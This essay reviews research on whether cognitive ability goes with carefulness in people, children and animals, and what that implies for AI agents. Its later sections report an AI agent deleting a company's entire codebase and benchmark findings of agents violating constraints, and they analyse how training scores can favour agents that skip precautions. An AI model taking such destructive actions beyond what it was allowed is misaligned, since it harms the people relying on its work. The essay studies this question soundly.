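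Among able employees, performance rose with conscientiousness up to a fairly high level. It then levelled off for roughly the most conscientious 13% of retail managers and 10% of food service and retail workers. At the consumer goods company, it fell among the most conscientious 28%. Able people therefore seem to gain little from extreme conscientiousness, perhaps because they spend time perfecting work that was already good enough. But able employees with low conscientiousness still performed worse than those with moderate levels, so high ability did not fully make up for low conscientiousness.

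The statistical evidence is also weak. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which consider only effects in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values of .042, .014 and .026. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no interaction.) Two-tailed tests would double these values, leaving only the result for retail managers below the usual threshold of .05.

Harris-Watson, Kung and colleagues prefer another measure of the interaction's size, by which it accounts for 30% to 66% of the relation between conscientiousness and performance. That share can be large even when the interaction makes very little difference to how well people work. They also suspect the pattern may not hold in jobs that demand great accuracy, such as surgery and air traffic control, where high conscientiousness may help everyone.

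### Safety behaviour

Overall job performance is a poor guide to accidents, so safety studies are more relevant to carefulness. *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) found that conscientious and agreeable people behaved more safely at work, while extraverted and neurotic people behaved less safely. Agreeableness probably matters because it includes concern for others.

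*The moderation of conscientiousness by cognitive ability when predicting workplace safety behavior* (2009), by Postlethwaite, Robbins and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether ability can replace care. They studied 219 people in a field setting and found that conscientiousness predicted safety behaviour only among those with lower ability. This is the compensatory pattern in the table, and if it held generally, employers could worry much less about able people who are careless.

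Shaffer (2025), in *Conscientiousness and health outcomes*, describes a possible mechanism, cognitive buffering, by which able people may recognise a harmful impulse and suppress it, or deliberately choose a better course of action. For example, a worker who finds safety goggles a nuisance might still wear them because she can picture what a metal splinter would do to her eye, while a less able colleague might wear them only if he habitually follows rules.

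The study by Postlethwaite and colleagues is too small to establish this. With 219 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction explained about 3.5% of the variance. The interactions that Harris-Watson, Kung and colleagues found in their two largest groups explained 0.5% and 0.6%. If the true interaction in safety behaviour were that small, an estimate from 219 people would have to be roughly three times the true size to reach significance.

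The lack of a relation among higher-ability people is also only weak evidence that conscientiousness doesn't matter for them. If they made up half of the sample, or about 110 people, a correlation below about .19 would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many of the correlations between conscientiousness and work outcomes are no stronger than that.

A larger study of health gives partial support. Shaffer used data from 1,661 American adults, who rated how well words such as "thorough" and "careless" described them and took a short ability test by telephone. More conscientious people believed more strongly that their health depended on their own actions, but this relation was weaker among abler people. The link from conscientiousness through this belief to self-rated health was .154 for people near the bottom of the ability range and .087 for those near the top, so it was about 44%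 weaker among the abler group but did not disappear. The outcomes were beliefs and self-reports, so the study doesn't show whether able people with careless habits avoided harm.

The size of a compensatory effect also depends on how researchers count accidents. Suppose carefulness halves a worker's risk and high ability halves it again. The table shows the result if a careless worker of low ability has eight accidents in 10,000 shifts.

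| | Careless | Careful | Accidents that care prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| High ability | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Care halves the risk of an accident for both able and less able workers, but it prevents fewer accidents among the able because they have fewer to begin with. A researcher would therefore find a compensatory interaction when analysing accident counts but not when analysing proportions. An employer who saw only the interaction might wrongly conclude that able workers hardly need to be careful, even though the careless ones have twice as many accidents as the careful ones.

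### Misconduct

Psychologists have studied how ability relates to misconduct more often than how it relates to accidents. Misconduct at work includes theft, rule-breaking and aggression towards colleagues. It is usually deliberate, whereas careless people may mean no harm, but misconduct and carelessness both often involve ignoring a risk for convenience. Able people might misbehave less because they can foresee the consequences.

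Harris-Watson, Miller and Carter (2024), in *Revisiting the Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior*, summarise the conflicting evidence on ability and misconduct at work. Stephan Dilchert and colleagues found a modest negative relation between the two in 2007, but a 2014 meta-analysis by Erik Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues found no clear relation. Criminologists, however, find that less able people commit more offences, even after allowing for social background. In Project A, more able soldiers were only slightly better disciplined.

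To reconcile these results, Harris-Watson, Miller and Carter propose that ability reduces misbehavior only among people who are inclined to misbehave. Criminologists often study adolescents, many of whom have little self-control, while employers tend not to hire or keep adults who have very little. Ability would then make less difference at work because fewer employees are inclined to misbehave.

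The researchers tested this on two samples of full-time American workers recruited online, one of 1,412 people and one of 1,241. Participants solved reasoning problems and anonymously reported their own misconduct. Anonymous self-reports reduce the risk that more able people look better behaved because they are harder to catch. The researchers averaged conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability into one trait they call stability. Among people low in stability, the more able ones reported less misconduct. The interaction between ability and stability was significant in both samples.

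This supports the idea that ability partly compensates for low self-control, but two features of the data could produce the same pattern. First, people high in stability report little misconduct, which leaves little for ability to reduce. Second, some participants may have been inattentive. Someone who clicks at random will fail the reasoning problems, get middling scores on the personality scales and appear to misbehave often, since most people who answer truthfully report little misconduct. Even a few such participants would make low ability appear to increase misconduct among people low in stability. The researchers removed 40% of respondents from one sample and 26% from the other, partly for inattention, but they may have missed some. Stability also combines three traits, so the main result doesn't show how far ability compensates for low conscientiousness in particular.

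A 2007 study of boys by Ozlem Ayduk and colleagues found the opposite interaction. Verbal intelligence was more closely related to aggression among boys with good self-control strategies. This fits the multiplicative model, since foreseeing trouble may help only those who can also hold back. Aggression and workplace safety are different outcomes, so this result and the one from Postlethwaite and colleagues could both be right. But together they give little reason to expect that ability generally makes up for poor self-control.

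### Why might able people have fewer accidents?

Even if high ability doesn't make up for carelessness, it may reduce accidents in its own right. A 2010 study by Elise Whitley and colleagues followed about 1.1 million Swedish men who had taken intelligence tests at conscription. Over roughly the next two decades, men with lower scores were more likely to go to hospital with an unintentional injury. The risk was about 15% higher for each standard deviation lower a man scored. Men with higher scores might have been more careful, better at recognising hazards, or less exposed to danger at work.

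Greater care is the least likely of these explanations, because even prudence correlates with ability at only .05. People one standard deviation higher in ability would therefore average only .05 standard deviations higher in prudence. If one standard deviation of prudence reduced the risk of injury by 20%, that difference would reduce it by about 1%. To explain the full 13%, one standard deviation of prudence would have to reduce the risk by about 94%.

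This calculation uses general habits, but able people might take care selectively, when they notice danger. Their advantage would then depend on noticing it. *Using worker characteristics personality and attentional distribution to predict hazard identification* (Aroke and colleagues, 2022) lists poor selective attention, mental errors and distractibility among the reasons people fail to recognise hazards. Construction workers have to divide their attention between the task and moving dangers around them. People who process information well should find this easier, even if they are no more cautious than their colleagues.

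It is hard to tell from accident records whether a worker failed to perceive a hazard or was careless about it. A worker who walks under a suspended load may not have seen it, or may have seen it and not bothered to go round. LeRoy, in *Personality trait and cognitive ability correlates of unsafe behaviours*, treats personality, attention and memory as possible causes of unsafe behaviour, but an accident report rarely shows which was responsible.

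Safer jobs probably explain part of the Swedish result. Men with higher cognitive ability more often work in offices, where a lapse of concentration is unlikely to injure anyone. The relation remained after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic position, but socioeconomic position is only a rough guide to how dangerous a job is, since a roofer and a bookkeeper may have similar incomes.

Comparing people in the same job would largely remove this problem, and comparing different precautions would help separate hazard perception from care. If abler workers are better at recognising hazards, their advantage should be greatest when the danger is unfamiliar, such as a scaffold loaded in an unusual way. They should have little advantage on routine precautions that everyone understands, such as switching off the power before opening a machine. If they also took those precautions more reliably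 than their colleagues, that would suggest greater care.

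## Are care and ability also separate across ages, species and genes?

The near-zero correlation between ability and conscientiousness comes from comparing people, most of them adults. A five-year-old and a fifteen-year-old differ much more in how well they reason than adults do, and so do a lemur and a chimpanzee. Over differences that large, ability and self-control might rise together even if they are unrelated among adults. The size of the difference also matters when comparing successive AI models, since each generation can do much more than the last.

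### How the same data can give two answers

Suppose a researcher gives eight children a reasoning test and a self-control test, each marked out of 20.

| Child | Age | Reasoning | Self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| E | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| F | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| G | 12 | 18 | 10 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 14 |

Among the seven-year-olds, the two better reasoners and the two weaker ones both average 6 on self-control, and the correlation between reasoning and self-control is zero. It is also zero among the twelve-year-olds, where both pairs average 12. But if the researcher pools all eight children, the correlation is .69, because the older children score higher on both tests.

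The size of this effect depends on how far apart the groups are. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by *d* standard deviations on both traits, and the correlation within each group is *w*. The correlation in the combined data is then:

r = (w + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

In the example, the averages differ by 6 points and the standard deviation within each age group is 2, so *d* is 3. The table shows results for other gaps, including cases where the more able members of each group have slightly less self-control.

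| Gap between the groups, in standard deviations | Combined correlation if it is 0 within each group | Combined correlation if it is −.20 within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .00 | −.20 |
| 0.5 | .06 | −.13 |
| 1 | .20 | .04 |
| 2 | .50 | .40 |
| 3 | .69 | .63 |
| 4 | .80 | .76 |

Both correlations are correct, but they apply to different choices. A teacher choosing a reliable pupil to look after the class hamster needs the correlation within one age group, and in this example the reasoning scores would not help. Someone choosing between a seven-year-old and a twelve-year-old could use the reasoning scores, but the children's ages would work just as well.

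The combined correlation also doesn't show that better reasoning causes better self-control. Height would correlate with both scores in a group of children of different ages, but growing taller doesn't make a child more patient.

### Growing up and growing old

Reasoning and self-control both improve quickly in childhood, so a study that mixes ages will find a strong correlation between them unless the researchers adjust for age. Malanchini and colleagues tested fluid intelligence and processing speed in about 1,000 twins aged roughly 8 to 15. They also measured self-regulation, using performance tests of executive function and questionnaires about impulse control, motivation and perseverance.

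The tests and the questionnaires measured largely different things, as they do in adults. Executive function still predicted reading and mathematics after Malanchini and colleagues accounted for fluid intelligence and processing speed, and some personality measures improved the prediction of reading further. Self-regulation is therefore at least partly separate from reasoning, even while both are still developing.

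Differences in maturity can also affect a study of children who are all the same age, because some develop faster than others. Suppose maturity varies with a standard deviation of one year, and each trait rises by half a standard deviation per year of maturity, but the two are otherwise unrelated. Maturity alone would then produce a correlation of .25 / 1.25, or .20. This could account for part of the .44 correlation between self-control and IQ among the Dunedin children, though probably not all of it.

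In adulthood, ability and conscientiousness no longer rise together as consistently. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* (Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2025) notes that fluid reasoning declines on average throughout adulthood, while acquired knowledge grows until about age 70. Older adults also tend to be more conscientious than younger ones. If 65-year-olds were one standard deviation below 25-year-olds in fluid reasoning but half a standard deviation above them in conscientiousness, combining the two groups would produce a correlation of −.11. If the test measured acquired knowledge instead, the correlation would be positive.

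Two traits can therefore be unrelated within a group and still rise together across groups that differ widely in capacity. Whether they do depends on what else differs between the groups. Between the ages of 7 and 12, children's brains mature, they spend years at school, and adults expect more of them. Any of these could improve both reasoning and self-control. Between 25 and 65, the changes that make people more conscientious evidently don't improve their reasoning.

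### Self-restraint in 36 species

Species differ in capacity even more than children of different ages do. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks, which Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, describes:

- In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in the same place. The experimenter then moves the food while the animal watches. An animal that searches the old place has failed to hold back a habit.
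- In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the side. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one. An animal that reaches straight for the food and hits the wall has failed.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and great apes did best. Social group size was not a strong predictor. If brain volume is a fair measure of cognitive capacity, restraint and capacity rise together across species, much as they do between the ages of 7 and 12. The comparison uses species averages, so it can't show whether the cleverest chimpanzees show more restraint than others.

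Studies of birds soon complicated this result. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Can Kabadayi and colleagues report that these three members of the crow family did as well as great apes on the cylinder task, despite having much smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird also did well.

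These results may only mean that volume is a poor way to compare the brains of birds and mammals. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that birds with larger brains do better than birds with smaller ones. Performance may therefore rise with brain size within each lineage, even though a crow can match an ape's score with a much smaller brain. Other researchers have suggested counting the neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. Crows have many of these neurons for their size, so their performance would fit their neuron count.

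Many parrots also have large numbers of these neurons and can solve difficult problems. But Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, found that four parrot species did much worse than crows on the cylinder task. Either parrots combine high ability with poor restraint, which would count against a general link between the two, or the task is a bad test of restraint.

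There is independent evidence that the task is at fault. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that domestic cats could match great apes and crows, but succeeded more often with large cylinders than with smaller ones. A cat's self-restraint presumably doesn't change with the size of the cylinder, so some differences between species may also come from how well the cylinder suited each animal's body or eyesight.

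The A-not-B task has problems too. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025), a reanalysis of MacLean's data, reports that only monkeys and apes scored better than they would have by guessing. The relation between brain size and restraint was also statistically significant among monkeys and apes, but not among other mammals. The comparison with chance included only six species of lemurs and their relatives, three species of birds and one rodent, so it could easily have missed a modest ability in those groups. Still, the evidence that restraint rises with brain size is strongest for monkeys and apes, and much weaker for mammals in general.

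Even a perfect score on these tasks would show only a simple kind of restraint. Beran objects that the results give no insight into how self-control evolved. Kabadayi and colleagues separate motor self-regulation, which means stopping an unhelpful movement, from self-control, which means turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. An animal that reaches round the cylinder gets its food at once, so it gives up almost nothing by holding back. *The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens* points out that species comparisons often rely on adults' average scores over a few trials, which don't show how the skill develops.

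Neither task tests whether an animal is careful, for example by checking its work or taking a precaution against a danger that may never arise. The species data make it plausible that basic restraint increases with cognitive capacity, at least among monkeys and apes, but they provide little evidence about whether carefulness does.

### Do the same genes affect both?

Genetic studies, which look at differences among people, can test whether conscientiousness and ability share causes. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare people's DNA at millions of points and estimate how much each common variant raises or lowers a trait. If the variants that raise one trait also tend to raise another, the two traits have a positive genetic correlation. The estimates for the two traits can come from different people, so nobody has to take both an ability test and a personality questionnaire.

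The largest study of this kind for the Big Five is *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* by Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025), published in its final form in 2026 as *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*. In data from 641,167 people, they found 131 variants associated with conscientiousness, compared with 3 in the previous large study. Together, common variants explain about 7% of the variation in conscientiousness scores, or 11% after correction for measurement error. The researchers compared personality with 67 behaviours and outcomes, including smoking, income and education, but none was a cognitive test.

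Londono-Correa and colleagues did make that comparison, in a preprint that uses data from people of European ancestry. They estimated the genetic influences on reaction time, fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge and educational attainment (how far people went in school and beyond). To keep the influences separate, they removed from each trait whatever it shared with the simpler ones before it. The remaining part of educational attainment, which they call non-cognitive, is unrelated to any of the cognitive tests.

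| Pair of traits | Genetic correlation |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and fluid reasoning | −.04 |
| Conscientiousness and the non-cognitive part of education | .21 |
| Openness and crystallised knowledge | .47 |

The first of these values is not near the middle of its published confidence interval (−.18 to −.03), where an estimate would normally lie, so at least one of the figures is probably a misprint. But every value in that interval is negative and fairly small. There is no sign that the variants that improve reasoning also make people conscientious.

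A genetic correlation this weak is what the ordinary correlations would lead us to expect. The correlation between two traits is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part, and the genetic part is:

√(heritability of the first trait × heritability of the second trait) × genetic correlation

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Values of .40 for conscientiousness and .50 for ability are typical of estimates from twin studies. With those values, a genetic correlation of −.04 would contribute about −.02 to the correlation between the two traits. This is the same as the observed correlation in Anglim and colleagues, so the environmental part would be close to zero. A genetic correlation of −.18 would contribute −.08, and the environment would have to contribute .06 in the other direction.

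This makes it less likely that the environment is hiding a positive genetic link between ability and conscientiousness by pushing less able people to be more diligent. If it were, the genetic correlation would be clearly positive. Genetic effects could still cancel each other out, because some variants could raise both traits while others raise one and lower the other.

This comparison requires reliable genetic estimates for both traits, and those for conscientiousness did well in one important test. Parents pass on their genes but also provide a home, so a variant may appear to affect a trait only because it is common in a certain kind of family. Schwaba and colleagues therefore checked whether DNA differences between fraternal twins, who grow up together, predict differences in their personality. The predictions were as accurate as those between unrelated people. Earlier studies found that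 predictions within families were only about 80% as strong for cognitive ability and about 60% as strong for educational attainment. Family background is therefore more likely to distort the genetic estimates for ability and education than those for conscientiousness.

Self-ratings are a bigger limitation. In Estonia, Schwaba and colleagues compared the genetic influences on people's self-ratings with those on ratings by people close to them. The genetic correlation was .68 for conscientiousness, the lowest of the Big Five, so the two kinds of rating share about 46% of their genetic variance (.68²). Genes therefore do affect conscientiousness as other people see it, but the near-zero correlation with reasoning might not be exactly the same if friends and relatives had supplied all the ratings.

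### What education requires besides ability

The method of removing cognitive influences from education comes from a 2021 study by Perline Demange and colleagues. They combined a genetic study of educational attainment in about 1.1 million people with one of cognitive performance in about 258,000. After they subtracted the genetic influences on cognitive performance, 57% of the genetic variance in educational attainment remained. They found 157 regions of the genome associated with this remainder. The remainder had a positive genetic correlation with conscientiousness, while the cognitive part had a negative correlation or none, according to *Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment*, a later study that builds on their results.

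The method makes the remainder unrelated to the cognitive part, so that separation isn't evidence of anything. The evidence comes from which part conscientiousness is related to. If conscientiousness were largely a consequence of ability, it should have been related to the cognitive part, and subtracting ability should have removed most of the connection between conscientiousness and education.

The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* argues that the subtraction was incomplete, so "non-cognitive" is a misnomer for the remainder. Demange and colleagues used a short test that can't have measured all of intelligence, and the remainder still had a genetic correlation of .31 with other intelligence tests. When Londono-Correa and colleagues used a wider range of cognitive tests, the remainder shrank from 57% to 44% of the genetic variance in education, as expected if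 the original remainder still included some ability.

But leftover ability is a poor explanation for the link with conscientiousness. If the remainder correlates at .31 with intelligence, and intelligence correlates at about −.04 with conscientiousness, leftover ability would contribute .31 × −.04, or about −.01, which would slightly weaken the link. The correlation of .21 that Londono-Correa and colleagues found must therefore come mainly from something else, such as persistence with schoolwork or family background.

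Carefulness is probably only a small part of what remains. A correlation of .21 means conscientiousness shares about 4% of the genetic variance of the non-cognitive part (.21²). Demange and colleagues found that the non-cognitive part had a positive genetic correlation with risk tolerance, which is nearly the opposite of caution. People can go far in education because they are curious, ambitious or willing to take chances, without being especially careful. These studies treat conscientiousness as one broad trait, so they can't show whether deliberation or prudence has a different genetic relation to ability.

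The genetic results also cover only variants that differ between living people. Humans and chimpanzees differ at many other points in their DNA, and some of those changes may have improved both reasoning and self-restraint. Nearly everyone alive would carry such changes, so a study of differences among people would not detect them.

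## When would a finding about people apply to AI systems?

Among adults, ability barely predicts carefulness. During childhood, and across monkeys and apes, ability and self-restraint rise together. AI developers need to know which pattern their systems will follow, especially for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as editing files or sending emails. Capability is how well an AI system performs tasks, as measured by benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The by-product view holds that a system becomes careful by becoming more capable, while the separate-disposition view holds that carefulness can vary independently of capability, so developers have to train and measure it separately.

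Some researchers have reasoned from people to AI. Armstrong, in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, observes that high intelligence doesn't seem to affect people's ethics much, and asks whether the same would be true of AI. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, note that personality often predicts people's harmful behaviour better than intelligence does, and argue that safety researchers have neglected the personalities of language models. Applied to carefulness, the argument has three premises:

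1. Carefulness and ability are separate in people.
2. Carefulness in an AI system is the same kind of thing as carefulness in a person.
3. Whatever keeps carefulness and ability separate in people also keeps them separate in AI systems.

The conclusion is that carefulness and capability are separate in AI, which could mean any of these claims, from weakest to strongest:

- A capable but careless agent is possible.
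- We should expect capable but careless agents unless developers train them to be careful.
- Carefulness will not improve as capability grows.

### What the human data could support

One example is enough to show that a mind can solve hard problems without habitually checking its work. People provide many, since about half of the most able tenth are below average in conscientiousness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. The agent may not have understood what its command would do, so the incident isn't clear proof of carelessness, but it shows that an agent can be useful enough to deploy and still do serious damage.

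Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes an older and more general claim about what is possible, called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. For example, a highly intelligent AI might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis would still be true if every developer gave its most intelligent systems good goals, which would make intelligence and good goals strongly correlated. Bostrom is therefore not using "orthogonal" in the statistical sense of "uncorrelated".

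The orthogonality thesis is about goals, and only part of carefulness depends on which goals an agent has. An AI that wanted only to count sand would have good reason to check its count, and a more intelligent one would be more likely to see that. But it would have no reason to avoid damaging nearby hotels unless the damage interfered with counting. The thesis therefore gives little reason to doubt that intelligent agents will guard against their own failure, but more reason to doubt that they will guard against harming others.

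Saying that we should expect careless agents is a claim about how often they will occur. The human figure of about one half would apply to AI only if the causes behind it also operated in AI. Even without that assumption, the human data count against a general rule that competence brings care. If care were simply part of competence, the most able adults would also be the most careful, and they aren't. Anyone who expects care to come with capability in AI therefore needs a reason specific to how developers build AI.

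The human data can't show that carefulness will stay the same as AI capability grows. The correlations come from comparing adults with one another, whereas a forecast about AI compares older models with newer ones. Capability and carefulness could also rise together across models without either affecting the other, if a developer worked on both in every new version.

Even if AI systems become more careful, they could cause more harm. Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison of the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger. Suppose a new model makes serious mistakes a quarter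 as often as the old one, but people trust it with work in which each mistake does ten times the damage. The total damage would be 2.5 times as large.

### Do the premises hold?

The premise that conscientiousness and cognitive ability are separate in people is well supported when adults rate their own habits. It is less well supported for behaviour in tests, where people with higher cognitive ability wait longer for rewards and more often avoid tempting wrong answers.

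We can reasonably compare carefulness in AI with conscientiousness in people if we define carefulness by behaviour. An agent can reread its instructions, test its code or make a backup before deleting anything, and a researcher can count how often it does these things.

The comparison is weaker if conscientiousness means a lasting trait. An adult's conscientiousness usually changes slowly, but Fitz and colleagues changed language models' conscientiousness with a short instruction. They told a model to respond as someone who was, among other things, extremely messy, lazy, negligent and careless, and then gave it a 300-item personality questionnaire. Its conscientiousness score moved towards 1 on a five-point scale, while the opposite instruction moved it towards 5. A trait that depends this much on instructions may belong to the combination of model and prompt rather than to the model alone.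 Fitz and colleagues also warn that the Big Five may be the wrong set of traits for language models, because statistical analyses of model outputs have found partly different dimensions.

In people, conscientiousness and cognitive ability may appear separate partly because ability is measured by tests of best performance and conscientiousness by questionnaires about habits. Researchers can remove this mismatch with an AI agent by recording both its success and its precautions on the same task. But the capability score may then depend partly on how careful the agent is. Instructing the models to be careless lowered their scores on a general-knowledge test as well as on safety tests.

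The premise that the same causes operate in AI is the hardest to defend. Psychologists don't agree on why ability and conscientiousness are separate in people. Genetic studies suggest that the variants that improve reasoning do little to increase conscientiousness, but a language model has no genes. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numerical settings, and the same training can change both its skills and its habits. Whether training improves both depends on the examples developers use and the behaviour they reward.

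The premise could therefore be true of one developer's models and false of another's. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the larger model more often behaved worse than the smaller one in one model family, and more often behaved better in another. We can't predict from the human data which pattern a new model will follow.

### Long tasks punish slips

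The psychologist Steven Pinker defends a version of the by-product view in *We’re told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018). He rejects stories in which a brilliant AI causes a disaster through an elementary misunderstanding, such as flooding a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. In his view, the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and the ability to work out what a speaker means are intelligence itself, rather than something engineers add to it.

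A stronger argument for the by-product view doesn't depend on how we define intelligence. Long tasks give an agent many chances to fail, so an agent that often makes mistakes will rarely finish one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the calculation. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *t* times:

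chance of success = pᵗ

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (.99¹⁰⁰). Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises this to 90%.

| Steps in the task | 1% error rate per step | 0.1% error rate per step | 0.01% error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Suppose the agent gets 1% of steps wrong, but can catch nine out of ten mistakes by checking each step. Checking raises its success rate from 90% to 99% on a 10-step task, and from 37% to 90% on a 100-step task. If developers reward successful outcomes, training will strengthen the habit of checking, even if nobody has asked for careful behaviour.

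Agents still have an incentive to check their work when checking takes time, provided that the task is long enough. Suppose checking doubles the time each step takes, and developers reward the number of tasks completed per hour. An agent that doesn't check would complete 37 of 100 attempts at the 100-step task. In the same time, an agent that checks would make only 50 attempts but complete 45. On 10-step tasks, checking would reduce the number completed in that time from 90 to about 50. The incentive to check therefore grows as developers train agents on longer tasks.

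The calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant and that an agent can't correct its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested how language models perform when these assumptions don't hold. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then named one word at a time and asked the model to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best ordinary model they tested made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

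The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. Accuracy fell further when the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of previous turns. An early mistake can therefore reduce accuracy more than the formula implies, which makes checking more valuable. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but size alone did not stop past mistakes from causing new ones. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

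These results show that making a model more capable can reduce slips without any separate effort to make it careful. They don't show that the better models took more care, because models, like people, can make fewer mistakes by being more efficient rather than by checking more.

People have the same incentive, since an able accountant who never checks her work will sometimes ruin a long project. But she gets feedback on perhaps a few hundred projects in her career, often long after the mistake. Developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and adjust it based on the results. This difference in feedback is the most plausible reason carefulness might increase with capability in AI even though it doesn't in people.

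### What the training score leaves out

The argument from long tasks covers only errors that lower the training score. Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new server, and its score depends on whether the new server works. A careful agent makes a backup and checks that no other program uses the old server before deleting anything, while a careless one deletes the old records as soon as the new server is running. Both get full marks if the new server works, even when the careless agent has broken the company's billing system.

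Training may even slightly favour the careless agent. If the precautions add two steps to a 100-step task, an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step succeeds 90.3% of the time instead of 90.5%. The score doesn't reward the precautions themselves, so nothing offsets this small loss. Time limits or a penalty for using compute would further favour leaving them out.

Pinker's argument has a similar gap. An intelligent agent may recognize that the company needs its billing system, but it also has to give that need some weight when it chooses what to do. Pinker says in the same article that goals are extraneous to intelligence, and that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. His argument therefore gives good reason to expect that capable agents will understand what a careful person would do, but less reason to expect that they will do it when it takes time and brings no reward.

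Developers could lower the agent's score when it damages the billing system. That would make the agent more careful, but they would be training carefulness deliberately, as the separate-disposition view implies they should. This would also work only for harms that developers can anticipate and detect.

The by-product side's strongest reply is that habits may spread from one task to another. An agent that learns to recheck its code because mistakes lower its score might also recheck the address before sending an email. If checking is a general habit, training on some errors will also reduce errors that the score doesn't include. In people, though, the different parts of conscientiousness are only loosely correlated. Much of the disagreement between the two views depends on how far habits spread in AI agents, which has to be tested on the agents themselves.

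### How people and AI systems differ

Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster within the space of possible minds, so a relation too weak to notice among people could matter across AI systems that differ much more. If ability's relations with prudence (.05) and deliberation (−.01) stayed linear, with the same slopes, over a range of ability ten times as wide as the human range, the correlations would be roughly .45 and −.10 by the formula for range restriction. The human data are too imprecise to show whether the relation in AI would be moderately positive or slightly negative, and the relation might not stay linear over such a wide range.

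The narrow human range therefore weakens the claim that carefulness won't improve with capability. There is reason to expect some improvement among weak systems, because an agent that can't foresee that deleting a file will cause harm can't take care to avoid it. Nearly all adults can foresee such harm, so data on adults can't show this effect. But the narrow range also strengthens the claim that capable, careless agents are possible, because AI systems may combine abilities and habits in ways that no person does, such as expert programming with no hesitation before deleting data.

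People are also products of evolution and upbringing, while developers train AI systems. Pinker argues that human intelligence comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed system need not have these goals. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun similarly argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve and so has no survival instinct that would lead it to dominate others. This is a reason to expect fewer hostile motives in AI, but a system can be careless without being hostile. AI systems also lack some of the experiences that teach people caution, unless their training includes something similar. A carpenter who is careless with a saw may lose a finger, and a child who breaks a neighbour's window gets into trouble.

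This difference favours the by-product view for errors that lower the training score, because training discourages those errors more directly than experience at work does. For other errors, it favours the separate-disposition view. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of careful work, so they may pick up some human caution. But they also learn from it what careless people do, as the experiments with personality instructions show.

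Developers can also set an AI system's traits deliberately, which parents and employers can't do with people. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources. They wrote a description of the character they wanted, including statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They gave the description to a copy of each model and trained the original, which never saw it, to respond as the copy would. They wanted the models to be moderately cautious, for example by choosing a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5.

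All four models followed the description when it was in their instructions, but training them to behave that way without it worked much better in the two Gemma models than in the two Qwen models. On a general-knowledge test scored from 0 to 1, the trained models stayed within .015 of the originals. As side effects of the training, all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on gambles near the intended threshold. Aversion to gambling is only one part of carefulness, but Dhoot and colleagues show that developers can change it while leaving general knowledge almost unchanged, which favours the separate-disposition view.

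It also means that a correlation between carefulness and capability in AI would partly reflect developers' choices. The correlation would be positive if developers put the most safety work into their most capable models, and could be negative if they rushed those models to market with less. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, make this point about current AI systems. They cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and attribute this largely to deliberate safety training rather than to intelligence.

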